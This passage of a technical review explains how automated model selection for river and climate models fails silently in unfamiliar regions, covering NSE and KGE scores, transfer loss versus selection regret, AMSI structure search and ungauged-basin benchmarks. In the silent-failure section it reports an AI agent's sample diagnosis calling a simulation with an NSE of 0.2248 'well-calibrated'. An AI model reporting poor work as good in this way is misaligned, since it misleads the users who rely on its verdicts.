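# Automated model selection in unfamiliar regions and regimes: how it fails without warning

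## What automated model selection does and what counts as a silent failure

Automated model selection picks one model or method from a set of candidates by a rule or a score, without a person judging each case. Hydrologists use it to choose a model for simulating a river. Climate scientists can use it for downscaling, deriving local climate detail from the coarse output of a global climate model. It is also the core of AutoML, software that chooses and tunes a machine-learning pipeline for a dataset.

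The main reason to automate the choice is the number of places that need a model. Johnson (2023), in *Comprehensive Analysis of the NOAA National Water Model*, examined where the main US river-forecasting model does well and badly, and concluded that different places need different model formulations. NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, is building a successor called NextGen that allows this. It divides the contiguous United States into about 800,000 catchments, far too many for experts to consider one at a time. But software can only compare candidates where measurements exist, and people often need to use the selected model where there are none.

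### One river, from candidates to use

Suppose a gauge has recorded a river's flow every day for twenty years. A river model uses the weather over the basin, mainly rain and temperature, to calculate how much water should pass the gauge. The selector, the part of the system that chooses a model, starts from a list of such models. *Machine Learning for a Heterogeneous Water Modeling Framework* (Frame, Araki and colleagues, 2025) used four for NextGen: a neural network with a memory of past weather, a simplified conceptual model of soil and groundwater, the existing National Water Model, and a linear regression that predicts flow from rain.

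Software fits each candidate model by adjusting its parameters, such as how much water the soil can hold, until the simulated flow follows the measured flow. It then scores each model against measured flow, preferably from years not used for fitting, and selects the one with the highest score.

People also need forecasts for ungauged basins, which have no flow measurements to calibrate or check a model against. *Developing Formulation and Parameter Regionalization Capabilities* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes NOAA software that assigns models to such basins. Calibration experiments guide the choice of model in basins with enough observations. The software then pairs each basin that lacks them with a physically similar or nearby "donor" basin and copies the donor's model and parameters across.

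The calibration region is the set of places, periods or problems that supplied the data for fitting and choosing the model. The target is the place, period or problem to which the chosen model is then applied. A regime is a set of conditions under which a system behaves in a characteristic way, such as drought, snowmelt or a warmer climate. A target can be the same river twenty years later, if the regime has changed.

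In *Testing the Temporal and Spatial Transferability of a Water Balance Model*, Degenne, Bourgin and colleagues tested a simple annual model on 3,044 catchments in eight countries, first on years and then on catchments that were not used to fit it. Accuracy fell more in the new catchments, mainly because the model estimated their long-term average flow poorly. The periods did not differ strongly in climate, so the comparison does not show how the model would perform in a new regime.

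### Three kinds of selector

The simplest selector tries candidate models on the calibration data and keeps the one that scores best. The method in *Investigating the model hypothesis space* chooses this way among 7,488 river-model structures while fitting their parameters. Kerschke, Hoos and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Algorithm Selection*, call the general version per-set selection, which runs every algorithm on cases "deemed to be representative" of those to come and picks one winner for the whole set of problems. When the target is unfamiliar, the calibration cases are not representative of it.

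A recommender instead learns from past cases which candidate suits which sort of problem, so it can choose a model for a new problem from a description of its features alone. Frame and colleagues trained a random forest, an average of many decision trees, to predict each model's score from catchment attributes, using basins drawn from a set of 495 gauged ones. The same attributes are available for ungauged basins, so the forest can predict scores there too. Their system blends the candidates rather than picking one, weighting each by its predicted score and dropping any that falls more than 0.2 below the best on a rescaled version of the score.

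The newest selector is an AI agent, a language model that plans, writes and runs code, and uses tools over many steps. In *HydroMind*, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave one a toolkit of 84 hydrological models and 22 evaluation metrics and left the research decisions to it. In one study, the agent chose 531 basins and used 1999–2008 for training, 1980–1989 for choosing between models and 1989–1999 for the final evaluation. A search by score takes the calibration region and the score as given, but this agent chose them as well as the model.

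### The two scores

Two scores dominate the hydrological evidence. The older is the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, or NSE:

NSE = 1 − Σ(simulated − observed)² / Σ(observed − mean observed)²

The sums run over all time steps. A perfect simulation scores 1, and a model that does only as well as predicting the average flow every day scores 0. The score has no lower limit.

The Kling–Gupta efficiency, or KGE, combines three properties of the simulation:

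KGE = 1 − √[(r − 1)² + (α − 1)² + (β − 1)²]

Here r is the correlation between simulated and observed flow, α is the standard deviation of the simulated flow divided by that of the observed flow, and β is the mean simulated flow divided by the mean observed flow. A perfect simulation again scores 1.

Four days of invented flow, in millimetres per day over the basin, are enough to compute both.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | NSE | KGE |
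|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 1 | 2 | 6 | 3 | | |
| Smooth model | 1.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 3 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| Spiky model | 2 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

The observed mean is 3, and the squared departures from it add up to 14. The smooth model's squared errors add up to 1.5, so its NSE is 1 − 1.5/14, or 0.89. The spiky model's add up to 2, so its NSE is 0.86. Both models match the observed mean, so β is 1 for each. The smooth model has a correlation of almost 1, but its flows vary only 0.68 times as much as the observed flows, which lowers its KGE to 0.68. The spiky model's flows vary as much as the observed flows, so its KGE equals its correlation, 0.93. A selector would therefore pick the smooth model if it used NSE but the spiky model if it used KGE.

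The two scores also conflict outside this invented example. *Kling-Gupta linear regression* (Tyralis and Papacharalampous, 2026) proves that no way of estimating the coefficients of a linear regression maximises both NSE and KGE. Ordinary least squares maximises NSE, but its predictions vary less than the observations. Maximising KGE restores the variance but lowers NSE.

Predicting the average flow every day also scores differently on the two scales. Knoben, Freer and Woods (2019), in *Inherent benchmark or not?*, showed that it gives an NSE of 0 but a KGE of 1 − √2, or about −0.41. A model with a slightly negative KGE can therefore still do better than predicting the average.

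The same score can also mean different things on different rivers. If a model's only error is a constant excess b, its NSE is 1 − (b/σ)² and its KGE is 1 − b/μ, where σ and μ are the standard deviation and mean of the observed flow. On a steady river σ is small, so the same excess lowers NSE far more. Knoben and colleagues added 0.45 mm per day to the record of a steady US river and got an NSE of −0.95 and a KGE of 0.61. When they added 0.7 mm per day to the record of a very variable river, they got an NSE of 0.96 and a KGE of 0.03.

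### Splitting the loss in two

A chosen model may score worse at the target because the target is hard and every candidate does badly there, or because the selector passed over another candidate that would have done well. The drop in score alone is not enough to tell which happened.

Write S_A for a candidate's score in the calibration region and S_B for its score at the target, using the parameters it brought along. Let m be the chosen model, and let "best S_B" be the highest score any candidate reaches at the target. Then:

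S_A(m) − S_B(m) = [S_A(m) − best S_B] + [best S_B − S_B(m)]

The first bracket is the transfer loss and the second is the selection regret. The identity is trivial, since it only subtracts best S_B and adds it back, but the two parts require different repairs. The following example uses three invented models and two possible targets.

| | Calibration region | Dry target | Odd target |
|---|---|---|---|
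| Model P (chosen) | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Model Q | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| Model R | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Total drop for P | | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Transfer loss | | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Selection regret | | 0.25 | 0.00 |

P scores highest in the calibration region, but its score drops by 0.45 at either target. At the dry target, more than half of that drop is regret. A better selector could have recovered 0.25 by choosing R, which was the worst candidate in the calibration region but would have scored 0.65 here. At the odd target, all the candidates do poorly and P is still the best of them, so improving the result requires a better model or more data, not a better selector.

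Transfer loss, unlike regret, can be negative, when the target is easier than the calibration region. Suppose P scores 0.85 at a third target and Q scores 0.92. The total drop is zero, so a user who compares the scores before and after sees nothing wrong, even though the regret is 0.07.

Transfer loss and regret both depend on which candidates are included. Adding a fourth model that scores 0.75 at the dry target would move 0.10 from transfer loss to regret, even though P performs exactly as before. Transfer loss also compares scores from two different rivers, so some of it may come from differences in the flow variability in NSE's denominator rather than from worse simulation. Regret avoids that problem because it compares candidates on the same measurements. If the target record is short, though, luck will inflate the top candidate's score and make regret look larger than it is.

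Measuring a selector against the best choice in hindsight is established practice elsewhere. Kerschke and colleagues describe the "virtual best solver", an imaginary selector that picks the best algorithm for each problem. On combinatorial problems, leading selectors had closed between 25% and 96% of the gap between the best single algorithm and this ideal. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) applies the idea to image classifiers. A selector picks one trained network using only the original data, and the paper measures its regret against the network that performed best on corrupted images.

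A study that tests a single model in a new place has only one candidate to select, so its regret is zero by construction. Such a study can show that models transfer poorly, but it provides no evidence that selectors make bad choices.

### Changes that show and changes that do not

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build a model and the data the model is later applied to. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) uses the standard terms covariate shift, for a change in the inputs, and concept shift, for a change in the relation between inputs and output. For a river, a run of hotter and drier years is a covariate shift. If farmers drill wells and the same rain now yields a third less flow, that is a concept shift.

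Anyone with weather data for the target can look for the first kind, because this only requires comparing inputs. Detecting the second kind requires a flow measurement. Suppose the gauge closes and there are two possible futures with identical weather, one with the new wells and one without. The calibration record, the weather data and every candidate's simulated flow are the same in both futures, so any check computed from them must give the same answer, even though the model's true accuracy differs.

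*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proved the general version for classifiers. Even with complete knowledge of the original data and of the target's inputs, nobody can determine accuracy at the target unless some assumption singles out one input–output relation there. Methods that estimate accuracy without target measurements have to make such an assumption, commonly that the relation has stayed the same, according to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026). That may be reasonable for a neighbouring basin with the same geology. It is false for the wells, but the methods would still produce an estimate that looks just as sound.

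Detecting a change in the inputs does not establish that a model has failed, either. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) point out in *Failing Loudly* that data shift constantly in practice and that many shifts are harmless, but that the error at the target cannot be computed directly without measured outcomes. When the target's inputs lie outside those in the calibration region, such as temperatures the basin has never had, Chen and Xia show that the original data place no constraint on the relation between inputs and outcomes there. The usual measure of how far that relation has changed therefore has no definite value. Their own measure avoids this problem by comparing outcomes at nearby inputs, but it requires measured outcomes from both the calibration region and the target.

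The two kinds of shift do not correspond one-to-one to the two parts of the loss. For example, Model R in the table might be the candidate that handles dry days best. It would then do better than P on a target with more dry days, creating regret for P, even if rain turned into flow as before.

### When a failure is silent

A silent failure is a large loss of accuracy that the system's output does not reveal to its user. What counts as large depends on the use. For streamflow, *HydroAgent* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses a common rubric that rates an NSE of 0.50 or less as unsatisfactory and one above 0.70 and up to 0.85 as good. By this rubric, Model P falls from good to unsatisfactory at both targets.

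The user of P receives a series of daily flows there, in the usual units and with a plausible shape. If a score comes with it, it is the 0.85 from the calibration region. Rabanser and colleagues write that machine-learning systems "tend to fail silently", whereas in ordinary software a compiler catches many mistakes and others trigger warnings or exceptions when the program runs.

A crash is not a silent failure, because the user can see that there is no forecast. A failure is also not silent if the system warns about the specific case, for example that this basin is drier than any used in the fitting. A general disclaimer does not count as a warning, because it appears under good and bad forecasts alike. Whether an error band gives warning depends on its width. If the river carries 8 cubic metres per second and the system forecast 20, give or take 15, the user had fair notice. With a forecast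 of 20, give or take 2, the failure is silent, and the narrow band makes it worse by suggesting that the forecast is precise.

A failure is silent if the system's output gives no warning of it, even if a hydrologist who knows the valley might spot it at once or a simple comparison of rainfall records might have revealed it. A sample diagnosis printed by Li and colleagues is a borderline case, because it describes a simulation with an NSE of 0.2248 as "well-calibrated". The NSE value shows the failure to a user who knows the scale, but a user who relies on the verdict will miss it.

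## Automated search for a river model, and what its score misses

Automatic Model Structure Identification (AMSI) assembles river models from interchangeable parts instead of choosing from a list of finished models. *Automatic Model Structure Identification for Conceptual Hydrologic Models* (Spieler, Mai and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method because hydrologists still had no clear guidelines for choosing a model's structure, meaning its set of water stores and flow equations. Later work compared AMSI's choices with an exhaustive search of the same candidates, which makes it possible to tell whether a poor choice came from the search or from the score used to rank the models.

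### How the search works

A conceptual river model treats a basin as a few connected stores of water. Rain fills an upper soil store, some of the water evaporates, some seeps into a lower store, and both stores release water to the river. A modeller can describe each process with different equations or leave it out. The candidate models in *How good does Automatic Model Structure Identification work?* (Spieler, 2021) have one or two soil stores and nine optional processes, three of which have several alternative equations. These choices allow 13,824 combinations.

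AMSI represents each candidate as 29 numbers. Nine are integers that encode the structure. For example, 0 might leave out capillary rise, the upward movement of water from the lower store, and 1 might include it. The other 20 are continuous parameters, such as the size of a store or the rate at which it drains. One optimiser searches both kinds together by repeating four steps:

1. Change some of the 29 numbers at random.
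2. Build the model that the integers describe and run it on the weather record with the current parameters.
3. Compare the simulated flow with the measured flow and calculate a single score.
4. Keep the new numbers if the score has improved, and otherwise go back to the old ones.

The optimiser, dynamically dimensioned search, changes many numbers at a time early on and only a few towards the end. Spieler allowed each search up to 25,000 rounds and ran 100 searches per river from different starting points.

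Searching structure and parameters together is harder than fitting one fixed model. No structure in this set uses more than 12 parameters, but the search always carries all 20. If the current structure has no lower store, changing that store's drainage rate does nothing and wastes a round. Spieler, Mai and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Conditional Parameter Estimation for Automatic Model Structure Identification*, proposed changing only the parameters in use. The best value of a shared parameter can also differ between structures, so a better structure can score worse than the old one on its first trial because it starts with parameter values tuned for the old one.

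In the paper that introduced AMSI, the researchers first generated synthetic flow records with known structures and checked that AMSI could identify those structures from the records. This tests only the search, since the right answer is among the candidates and the records contain no measurement errors. They then applied AMSI to 12 real US catchments. It found structures that reproduced the flow, but the structures varied a great deal from one search to the next because many of them scored almost the same.

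### Many structures, nearly one score

Different models, or different parameter values in one model, can fit the measurements about equally well, which hydrologists call equifinality. To find out how common it is, Spieler and Niels Schütze fitted the candidates one at a time on the same 12 catchments. They left out combinations that make little sense, such as a lower store with no outlet, leaving 7,488 structures. *Benchmarking Automatically Identified Model Structures with a Large Model Ensemble* (Spieler, 2022) reports how far KGE fell from the top-ranked structure in each catchment to lower-ranked ones.

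| Structures included | Smallest KGE spread in any catchment | Largest KGE spread in any catchment |
|---|---|---|
| Top 100 | 0.006 | 0.033 |
| Top 1,000 | 0.028 | 0.066 |
| Top 3,500 | 0.076 | 0.284 |

So in every catchment, a hundred different structures had KGE scores within 0.033 of one another. AMSI often failed to return the structures at the top of the exhaustive ranking, which Spieler called "somewhat disappointing". But the optimiser was designed to find good solutions rather than the single best one, and the structures barely differed in KGE.

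The score is also less precise than it looks, because it depends on which days happen to be in the record. *How many models do we need to simulate hydrologic processes* (Knoben, Raman and colleagues, 2025) took this into account when comparing 36 models in 559 basins. Very different models were so close in accuracy that it was very difficult to pick one unambiguously. A selector still has to return a winner, even when the ranking near the top is mostly noise.

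### Accurate models that misrepresent the river

If many structures score alike, other properties of the simulated flow may still distinguish them. Each hydrologic signature is a number that describes one aspect of a river's behaviour. The runoff ratio is the share of rain that becomes river flow. The baseflow index is the share of flow that comes from slow sources such as groundwater. Other signatures give the size of low and high flows, how often they occur, or the date by which half the year's water has passed.

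Spieler and Schütze's benchmark, *Investigating the model hypothesis space*, used signatures to check the models that KGE had favoured. It included AMSI's selections, the 7,488 structures and 45 established models with more varied designs. *Testing the Hydrological Adequacy of 7533 KGE Calibrated Conceptual Model Structures* (Spieler and Schütze, 2024) describes the test. A model counted as accurate if it performed well in both calibration and validation, with a KGE within 0.05 of the catchment's best. An accurate model also counted as adequate if its errors in monthly flow, yearly flow and ten signatures were below 50%.

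No model passed in nine of the 12 catchments. Of the other three, one had a single passing model and another had 49. In total, there were 57 passes among some 90,000 pairings of a model with a catchment, though many of those pairings had already failed on accuracy. The established models did no better than the rest, despite the decades of hydrological knowledge behind them.

Most of the losses came from monthly flows and signatures. Some models released too much water in autumn and too little in spring, and the two errors cancelled in the long-term average. Such errors can have little effect on the score. In an invented example, the observed flow is 6, 8, 1 and 1 units in winter, spring, summer and autumn, and the simulated flow is 6, 7, 1 and 2. The mean is exactly right, the correlation is 0.99, and the simulated flow varies 0.83 times as much as the observed flow. KGE is 0.83 and NSE is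 0.95, yet the model has doubled the autumn flow. Despite these high scores, the model would badly mislead a water manager who used it to estimate how low the river gets in autumn.

The models did well on the signatures closest to what KGE measures, including the runoff ratio and the size of high flows. They generally underestimated the baseflow index and made large errors in low flows and in how often high and low flows occur.

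The adequacy test is strict because a model must pass every part of it. A model with an independent 80% chance of meeting each of 12 requirements would meet them all only 7% of the time. In a river that almost dries up in summer, a 50% error can also be a trivial amount of water. And the 7,488 structures are variations on one basic design, so a single signature that is hard to match could rule out thousands of them. The pattern of failures is therefore more informative than their number. Errors were large where KGE gives little weight and small where it gives a lot, as one would expect if the choice of score determined where the models fit well.

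### How the winner fares in a second period

Spieler and Schütze fitted the benchmark's models to 1975–2000 and then ran them on 1950–1975. In most catchments, the scores fell little or not at all. For every catchment, Spieler and Schütze give a pair of KGE values, one for each period, for AMSI, the exhaustive search and the established models. In 24 of the 36 pairs, the 1950–1975 value is higher or at most 0.05 lower. The largest drop is from 0.85 to 0.44.

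A model's rank can fall sharply even when its score changes little. In nine of the 12 catchments, the calibration KGEs of the top 1,000 structures differed by less than 0.05. A winner there that lost 0.05 relative to its rivals would fall out of the top 1,000, though its user would see only a modest decline in KGE.

The clearest evidence on rank comes from the Guadalupe River in Texas, the driest of the three catchments in Spieler's 2021 experiment. That experiment used an earlier set of 6,912 structures. The ten best structures in calibration tended to use the same equation for outflow from the upper store, while the equation for the lower store seemed not to matter. In validation, the better structures tended to use one particular equation for the lower store and not to use a threshold-based one for the upper store. Spieler concluded that structures that perform well in calibration do not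 necessarily perform well in validation.

The loss in the same experiment can be roughly split into transfer loss and selection regret. The highest KGE that any of the 6,912 structures reached on the Guadalupe was 0.86 in calibration and 0.52 in validation. Those scores may belong to different structures, so the calibration winner's KGE fell by at least 0.34. That 0.34 is transfer loss, because no selector could have got more than 0.52 from these fitted candidates. If the winner scored below 0.52 in validation, the rest of its drop was selection regret. AMSI's 100 searches reached at most 0.85 in calibration, only 0.01 below the best structure, but at most 0.44 in validation, so the selection regret would have been at least 0.08 whichever one a user picked. Part of that gap may be luck, because 0.52 is the best of 6,912 attempts and 0.44 the best of 100.

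This kind of check can't reliably catch inadequate models, though. In the benchmark, models counted as accurate only if they performed well in both periods, yet almost all of them still failed on monthly flows or signatures. An error that doesn't show up in KGE in one period may not show up in the next either.

### Is the score at fault?

*Investigating the model hypothesis space* argues that AMSI searched its candidates effectively, and blames the poor signatures on relying on a single aggregated score. The exhaustive search supports the first claim. If AMSI had missed a group of accurate and adequate structures, fitting all 7,488 should have revealed it, but in nine catchments there was no such group.

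However, AMSI can only search structures it can build. Spieler found that an established model achieved a higher KGE in four of the 12 catchments. In three, that model was HBV, a widely used model with more stores than AMSI could assemble. In the fourth, it was a two-store model that AMSI could have built, so the difference there may come from better-tuned parameters.

Testing the second half of the defence requires a different experiment, because every model in the benchmark was fitted to KGE and the poor signatures could be due to either KGE or the models' equations. Separating the two requires fitting the same models with different scores. Wagener, Knoben and colleagues (2026) did this in *Metrics that matter*, with 47 models, eight scores and ten catchments around the world. They kept the 500 best parameter sets for each combination, discarded models that could not beat simple benchmarks,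 and compared 15 signatures.

The choice of score clearly affected eight of the 15 signatures, including the runoff ratio, the baseflow index and the size of both low and high flows. It usually predicted errors in these signatures better than the model structure did. This supports the defence, but Wagener and colleagues caution that the comparison involved 47 models and only eight scores, which can distort this measure of importance. Removing the worst models beforehand probably also made structure look less important than it is.

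For the other seven signatures, changing the score made no consistent difference. Some, such as the date by which half the year's flow has passed, were already easy to simulate. But none of the models could simulate rising limb density (a measure of how short the river's rises are) well, whichever score was used. A lack of snow equations is a more familiar structural fault, and it was visible in the ordinary scores. Only 12 of the 47 models simulate snow, and relatively few models beat the benchmarks in three snowy catchments.

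None of the eight scores did best on everything, either. A variant of KGE had the smallest total error but was still weak on the size of low flows. This variant uses rank correlation and compares the whole range of sorted flows instead of just their standard deviation. The logarithmic version of NSE, which modellers use to give low flows more weight, did reasonably well on their size but had the largest total error. Wagener and colleagues found a similar ranking in a separate evaluation period.

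So the score causes much of the problem, but replacing KGE with another single score would mostly exchange one set of errors for another. The study also measured errors relative to those of the other scores, not against the 50% limit, so we can't tell from it how many of the benchmark's models a better score would have made adequate.

Someone still has to choose the score before an automated search begins. Wagener and colleagues informally reviewed 60 modelling studies and found that most gave little or no reason for their choice of score. When there was a reason, it was often that the score was widely used or allowed comparison with earlier studies.

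### A different purpose, a different model

Changing the score also changes which structure the search selects. In *When Calibration Metrics Choose Your Model*, Spieler and Stadnyk (2026) ran AMSI on more than 13,500 structures for one catchment on the US East Coast. They designed 14 ways of calibrating for floods, droughts or general water management, and ran each one 50 times. Six used a single score, four combined several scores, and four treated the goals as separate objectives to show each structure's trade-offs between them.

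The preferred model structure differed with the purpose, so calling one model the best for this river is incomplete without saying what it is for. Suitable structures were easiest to find for average flows, harder for floods and hardest for droughts. Combining several scores reduced equifinality, where different models fit about equally well. Both approaches that used more than one criterion gave a more balanced picture of the river than single scores did. Results from one catchment are not enough to show which structure suits which purpose elsewhere.

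Selection regret can therefore arise without any change of place or climate. If software chooses a model for how well it simulates average flows, and a water agency uses that model to plan for drought, one of the rejected candidates may have been better for the job. The agency could not tell this from the chosen model's score.

The choice of score can also make a structure look more universal than it is. Spieler and Schütze (2023) ranked models by KGE in *Hydrological Signature Representation of 7533 KGE Calibrated Conceptual Model Structures*, and certain structures dominated across all 12 catchments. When they used signatures instead, no structure was preferred everywhere, and different models had merits under particular conditions. Someone who saw only the KGE ranking might reasonably assume one of the dominant structures was a safe choice for a new river.

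### Why a good fit for the wrong reasons may not travel

Modellers call a model "right for the wrong reasons" when it reproduces a river's flow but simulates processes that do not match those in the catchment. According to *Impact of dataset size on the signature-based calibration of a hydrological model*, many calibrated models score adequately but are inconsistent with how their catchments function.

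Such a model is likely to have trouble when it is applied elsewhere. For example, two invented structures might describe a basin that receives about 1,000 mm of rain every year and sends 400 mm of it to the river. Evaporation removes 60% of the rain in the first structure and a fixed 600 mm in the second. Both give the correct flow, and annual totals can hardly distinguish them as long as rainfall stays close to 1,000 mm. At a target with 700 mm of rain, the first gives 280 mm of flow and the second 100 mm. If the first is closer to the truth, a selector that chose the second will have a large regret there, and its calibration data contained almost no information that could have prevented the mistake.

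For AMSI, this remains an inference, because its studies tested models on the same river in another period, not in new regions. The studies show that many structures score almost alike and that high-scoring structures can get important parts of the flow wrong, which are two of the conditions for this kind of failure. They do not show that the models with the worst signatures lose the most accuracy elsewhere. AMSI also needs measured flow, so an ungauged basin would require another way of choosing a model, for example from catchment attributes.

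Older evidence points in the same direction but does not identify the cause. In *The influence of conceptual model structure on model performance*, van Esse, Perrin and colleagues (2013) studied 12 flexible structures in 237 French catchments and found that they performed poorly when the climate differed greatly between calibration and validation. The poor performance could reflect selection regret, if the structures chosen in calibration fitted well for the wrong reasons and others would have handled the new climate, or transfer loss, if none of the candidates could.

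Scoring well for the wrong reasons may also be harmless in some cases. If two neighbouring basins have similar soils, rainfall and seasons, errors that cancel in one may well cancel in the other, and a model with a poor baseflow index could still forecast floods in both. The risk grows as the basins differ more and as the new use depends more on the parts of the flow that the score misses.

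## Choosing a model for rivers without measurements

An ungauged basin has no flow record to score candidate models against, so a selector can choose in one of two ways. It can infer which model should suit the basin from maps and weather data, using attributes such as slope, soil and aridity. Or it can use the model that scored best in gauged basins everywhere. Hydrologists have tested both methods by treating gauged basins as ungauged, then checking the results against the flow records.

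### Can a basin's attributes point to its model?

Ley, Hellebrand and colleagues (2016), in *Is Catchment Classification Possible by Means of Multiple Model Structures?*, ran 12 model structures on 99 catchments in Germany, ranging from 10 to 1,826 square kilometres. In some catchments many structures did equally well, while in others one clearly beat the rest. They found no clear relationship between the models' relative performance and the catchments' characteristics. They advised comparing the models before choosing one, which is sensible but can't be done for an ungauged river.

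*Model structure differences influence performance more than number of parameters* (Knoben, Freer and Woods, 2019) compared 36 models in 559 US catchments. Climate did predict how much the choice of model matters. The gap between good and mediocre models widened as more of the year's precipitation fell as snow, because some of the models have no snow component. For high flows, most models did well in wet catchments with strong seasons and fewer did well in dry ones. The pattern was reversed for low flows, so a rule of thumb learned from floods would mislead someone planning for drought. The number of parameters did not correlate with performance, which rules out choosing the simplest or most detailed model as a shortcut.

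In *Identification of factors influencing hydrologic model performance using a top‐down approach*, Massmann (2019) tested eight models of increasing complexity in 574 US catchments. Aridity and the baseflow index were the most consistent predictors of performance, and models did worse where either was high. But some other correlations with performance changed sign between snowy, arid, eastern and western catchments. A recommender trained on one of those groups could therefore learn a relationship that is reversed in another.

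Clements, Pianosi and colleagues (2014), in *Defining prior probabilities for hydrologic model structures in UK catchments*, fitted a regression tree, a chain of yes-or-no splits, to six model structures and 89 catchments. The baseflow index, the runoff coefficient (also called the runoff ratio) and the average slope along the drainage paths were enough to predict which structure was more appropriate. Kiraz, Coxon and Wagener (2023), in *A priori selection of hydrological model structures in modular modelling frameworks*, compared two families of models in 998 British catchments and found that both had members that performed well. For the family that had evolved in the UK, the catchments also divided among the models as the researchers expected from their hydrology, and the division followed four hydrologic signatures.

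Hydrologists normally need a flow record to calculate signatures, as well as the baseflow index and runoff coefficient in the regression tree. A selector for an ungauged basin would have to estimate these values first, and any error would carry over into its choice of model. One possible source is a gridded national dataset like the one Massmann used for the baseflow index, which also covers basins without a gauge. But if the target basin is unlike the gauged ones, the dataset's value for it is itself an extrapolation.

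The German and British results conflict less than they seem to. Attributes can show that a basin will be hard to model, and they can rule out plainly unsuitable candidates, such as a model without snow for a mountain basin. Picking the best of the decent candidates is harder, partly because the highest score often depends largely on chance. In the AMSI benchmark, a hundred structures typically scored almost the same on one river, and no attribute can predict which of them will come out on top by luck. Choosing the wrong one also makes little difference to the score on which they nearly tied.

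How a study defines "the right model" probably also matters. Clements and colleagues judged a model structure by how likely a set of parameters was to make it behave acceptably, which should be a steadier label than a single top score. NOAA's prototype for NextGen blends the candidate models instead of choosing one.

The German catchments where one model structure clearly performed best are more worrying, because a wrong choice does the most harm there and Ley and colleagues found no clear way to predict the best structure from a catchment's characteristics.

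### Holding out a whole type of basin

The other option is to carry the gauged winner over to ungauged basins. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoBench*, provide the data to test this with a reasonably long list of candidates. They compared ten models on US rivers. One is the National Water Model, and another is a simple version of HBV, which they included as a modest baseline. The other eight learn from data:

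- The LSTM, or long short-term memory network, reads the weather day by day and updates an internal memory.
- The GRU is a lighter relative of the LSTM.
- The EA-LSTM ("entity-aware") uses the basin's fixed attributes only to control what enters the memory, whereas the ordinary LSTM receives them alongside the weather every day.
- The Transformer is a small version of the architecture behind language models.
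- TCN, DLinear, TSMixer and PatchTST are general-purpose designs for time series.

Each of these eight models received 180 days of five weather variables plus 18 basin attributes. Sun and colleagues trained them on data up to 2010 and tested them on 2011–2022, in a core group of 162 basins with nearly complete flow records.

The ungauged test divided the 162 basins into six clusters, grouping basins with similar attributes. Networks were trained on five clusters and predicted flow in the sixth, with each cluster held out in turn. A network therefore had to predict flow in a type of basin missing from its training data, which is harder than predicting flow in a new basin of a familiar type. For HBV, the test compared local calibration with parameters borrowed from neighbouring basins. The National Water Model was not part of this test.

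| Model | Median NSE, gauged | Median NSE, ungauged | Rank, gauged → ungauged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.674 | 0.484 | 1 → 3 |
| GRU | 0.665 | 0.499 | 2 → 2 |
| EA-LSTM | 0.633 | 0.529 | 3 → 1 |
| TCN | 0.595 | 0.420 | 4 → 4 |
| Transformer | 0.558 | 0.306 | 5 → 8 |
| HBV | 0.482 | 0.416 | 6 → 5 |
| PatchTST | 0.465 | 0.216 | 7 → 9 |
| DLinear | 0.439 | 0.375 | 8 → 6 |
| TSMixer | 0.323 | 0.363 | 9 → 7 |

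A selector that relies on gauged scores picks the LSTM, whose score then falls by 0.190 without gauges, from 0.674 to 0.484. The best score without gauges was the EA-LSTM's 0.529. The transfer loss is therefore 0.674 − 0.529 = 0.145, about three quarters of the drop, which no selector could have avoided if it had to use one of these nine models everywhere. The remaining quarter is the selection regret, 0.529 − 0.484 = 0.045, which came from choosing the wrong model.

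The ranking on gauged rivers was still informative. The same three models took the top three places in both tests, though in reverse order, and the rank correlation across all nine models was 0.75. On this evidence, gauged scores are good for discarding weak models but unreliable for ordering the strong ones, and a selector uses that order to choose a model.

The 0.045 regret has several limitations. It compares medians across basins. An ideal selector that chose separately for each basin would have a median of at least 0.529, and probably higher, so the regret against that standard is probably larger. Sun and colleagues found that the LSTM's overall score on gauged basins varied by about 0.01 when they repeated the training from different random starts. The regret is well above that, but networks may vary more on unfamiliar basins. Part of the transfer loss also comes from having fewer basins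 to train on when a cluster is held out.

The result is starker with a shorter list of candidates. Suppose an agency had only the Transformer and HBV to choose from. It would pick the Transformer, which scores 0.558 on rivers with gauges, against 0.482 for HBV. On rivers without gauges, the simpler HBV scores higher, 0.416 against 0.306. The Transformer's score drops by 0.252, of which 0.142 is transfer loss and 0.110, or over 40%, is regret from choosing the wrong model.

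Neither model in that pair is a strong example of its kind. Sun and colleagues tuned HBV by trying 60 random sets of parameters per basin and keeping the best. A proper calibration would probably raise its gauged score, perhaps above the Transformer's, in which case the selector would have chosen correctly. If HBV's parameters came from neighbouring basins in the held-out cluster, HBV also had an easier test than the networks. The Transformer's training was erratic. When Sun and colleagues retrained it for five successive test windows, its gauged score fell to 0.343 in one of them. The pair shows that a ranking can flip between gauged and ungauged basins, but it is weak evidence about Transformers in general.

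Sun and colleagues trained all the data-driven models for a single pass through the data, with few inputs and no tuning for individual models. This kept the comparison even, but it also made the scores modest. Well-tuned ensembles of LSTMs reach a median NSE of about 0.74 to 0.76 on a standard set of 531 US basins. Longer training might reduce the reordering if the EA-LSTM merely learns transferable patterns sooner, or increase it if extra training mostly teaches the LSTM more about the particular basins it has seen. The experiment does not show which would happen.

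### Opposite errors in dry basins

EvoBench also breaks the scores down by basin type and flow level, using a larger group of 1,139 gauged basins. In the 492 arid basins, the LSTM overestimated low flows by about 219% and underestimated peaks by about 30%, even though its median NSE was 0.50, which looks mediocre but usable.

Sun and colleagues write that the two errors cancel in a single score. That is literally true of the average bias, where an excess on dry days can offset a shortfall on wet ones. NSE squares each error, so errors of opposite sign cannot cancel there. The low-flow error still almost vanishes, though, because it is tiny in absolute terms. Take an invented dry river over 100 days:

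| | 90 dry days | 10 wet days | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed flow per day (mm) | 0.05 | 3.0 | 34.5 |
| Simulated flow per day (mm) | 0.15 | 2.1 | 34.5 |

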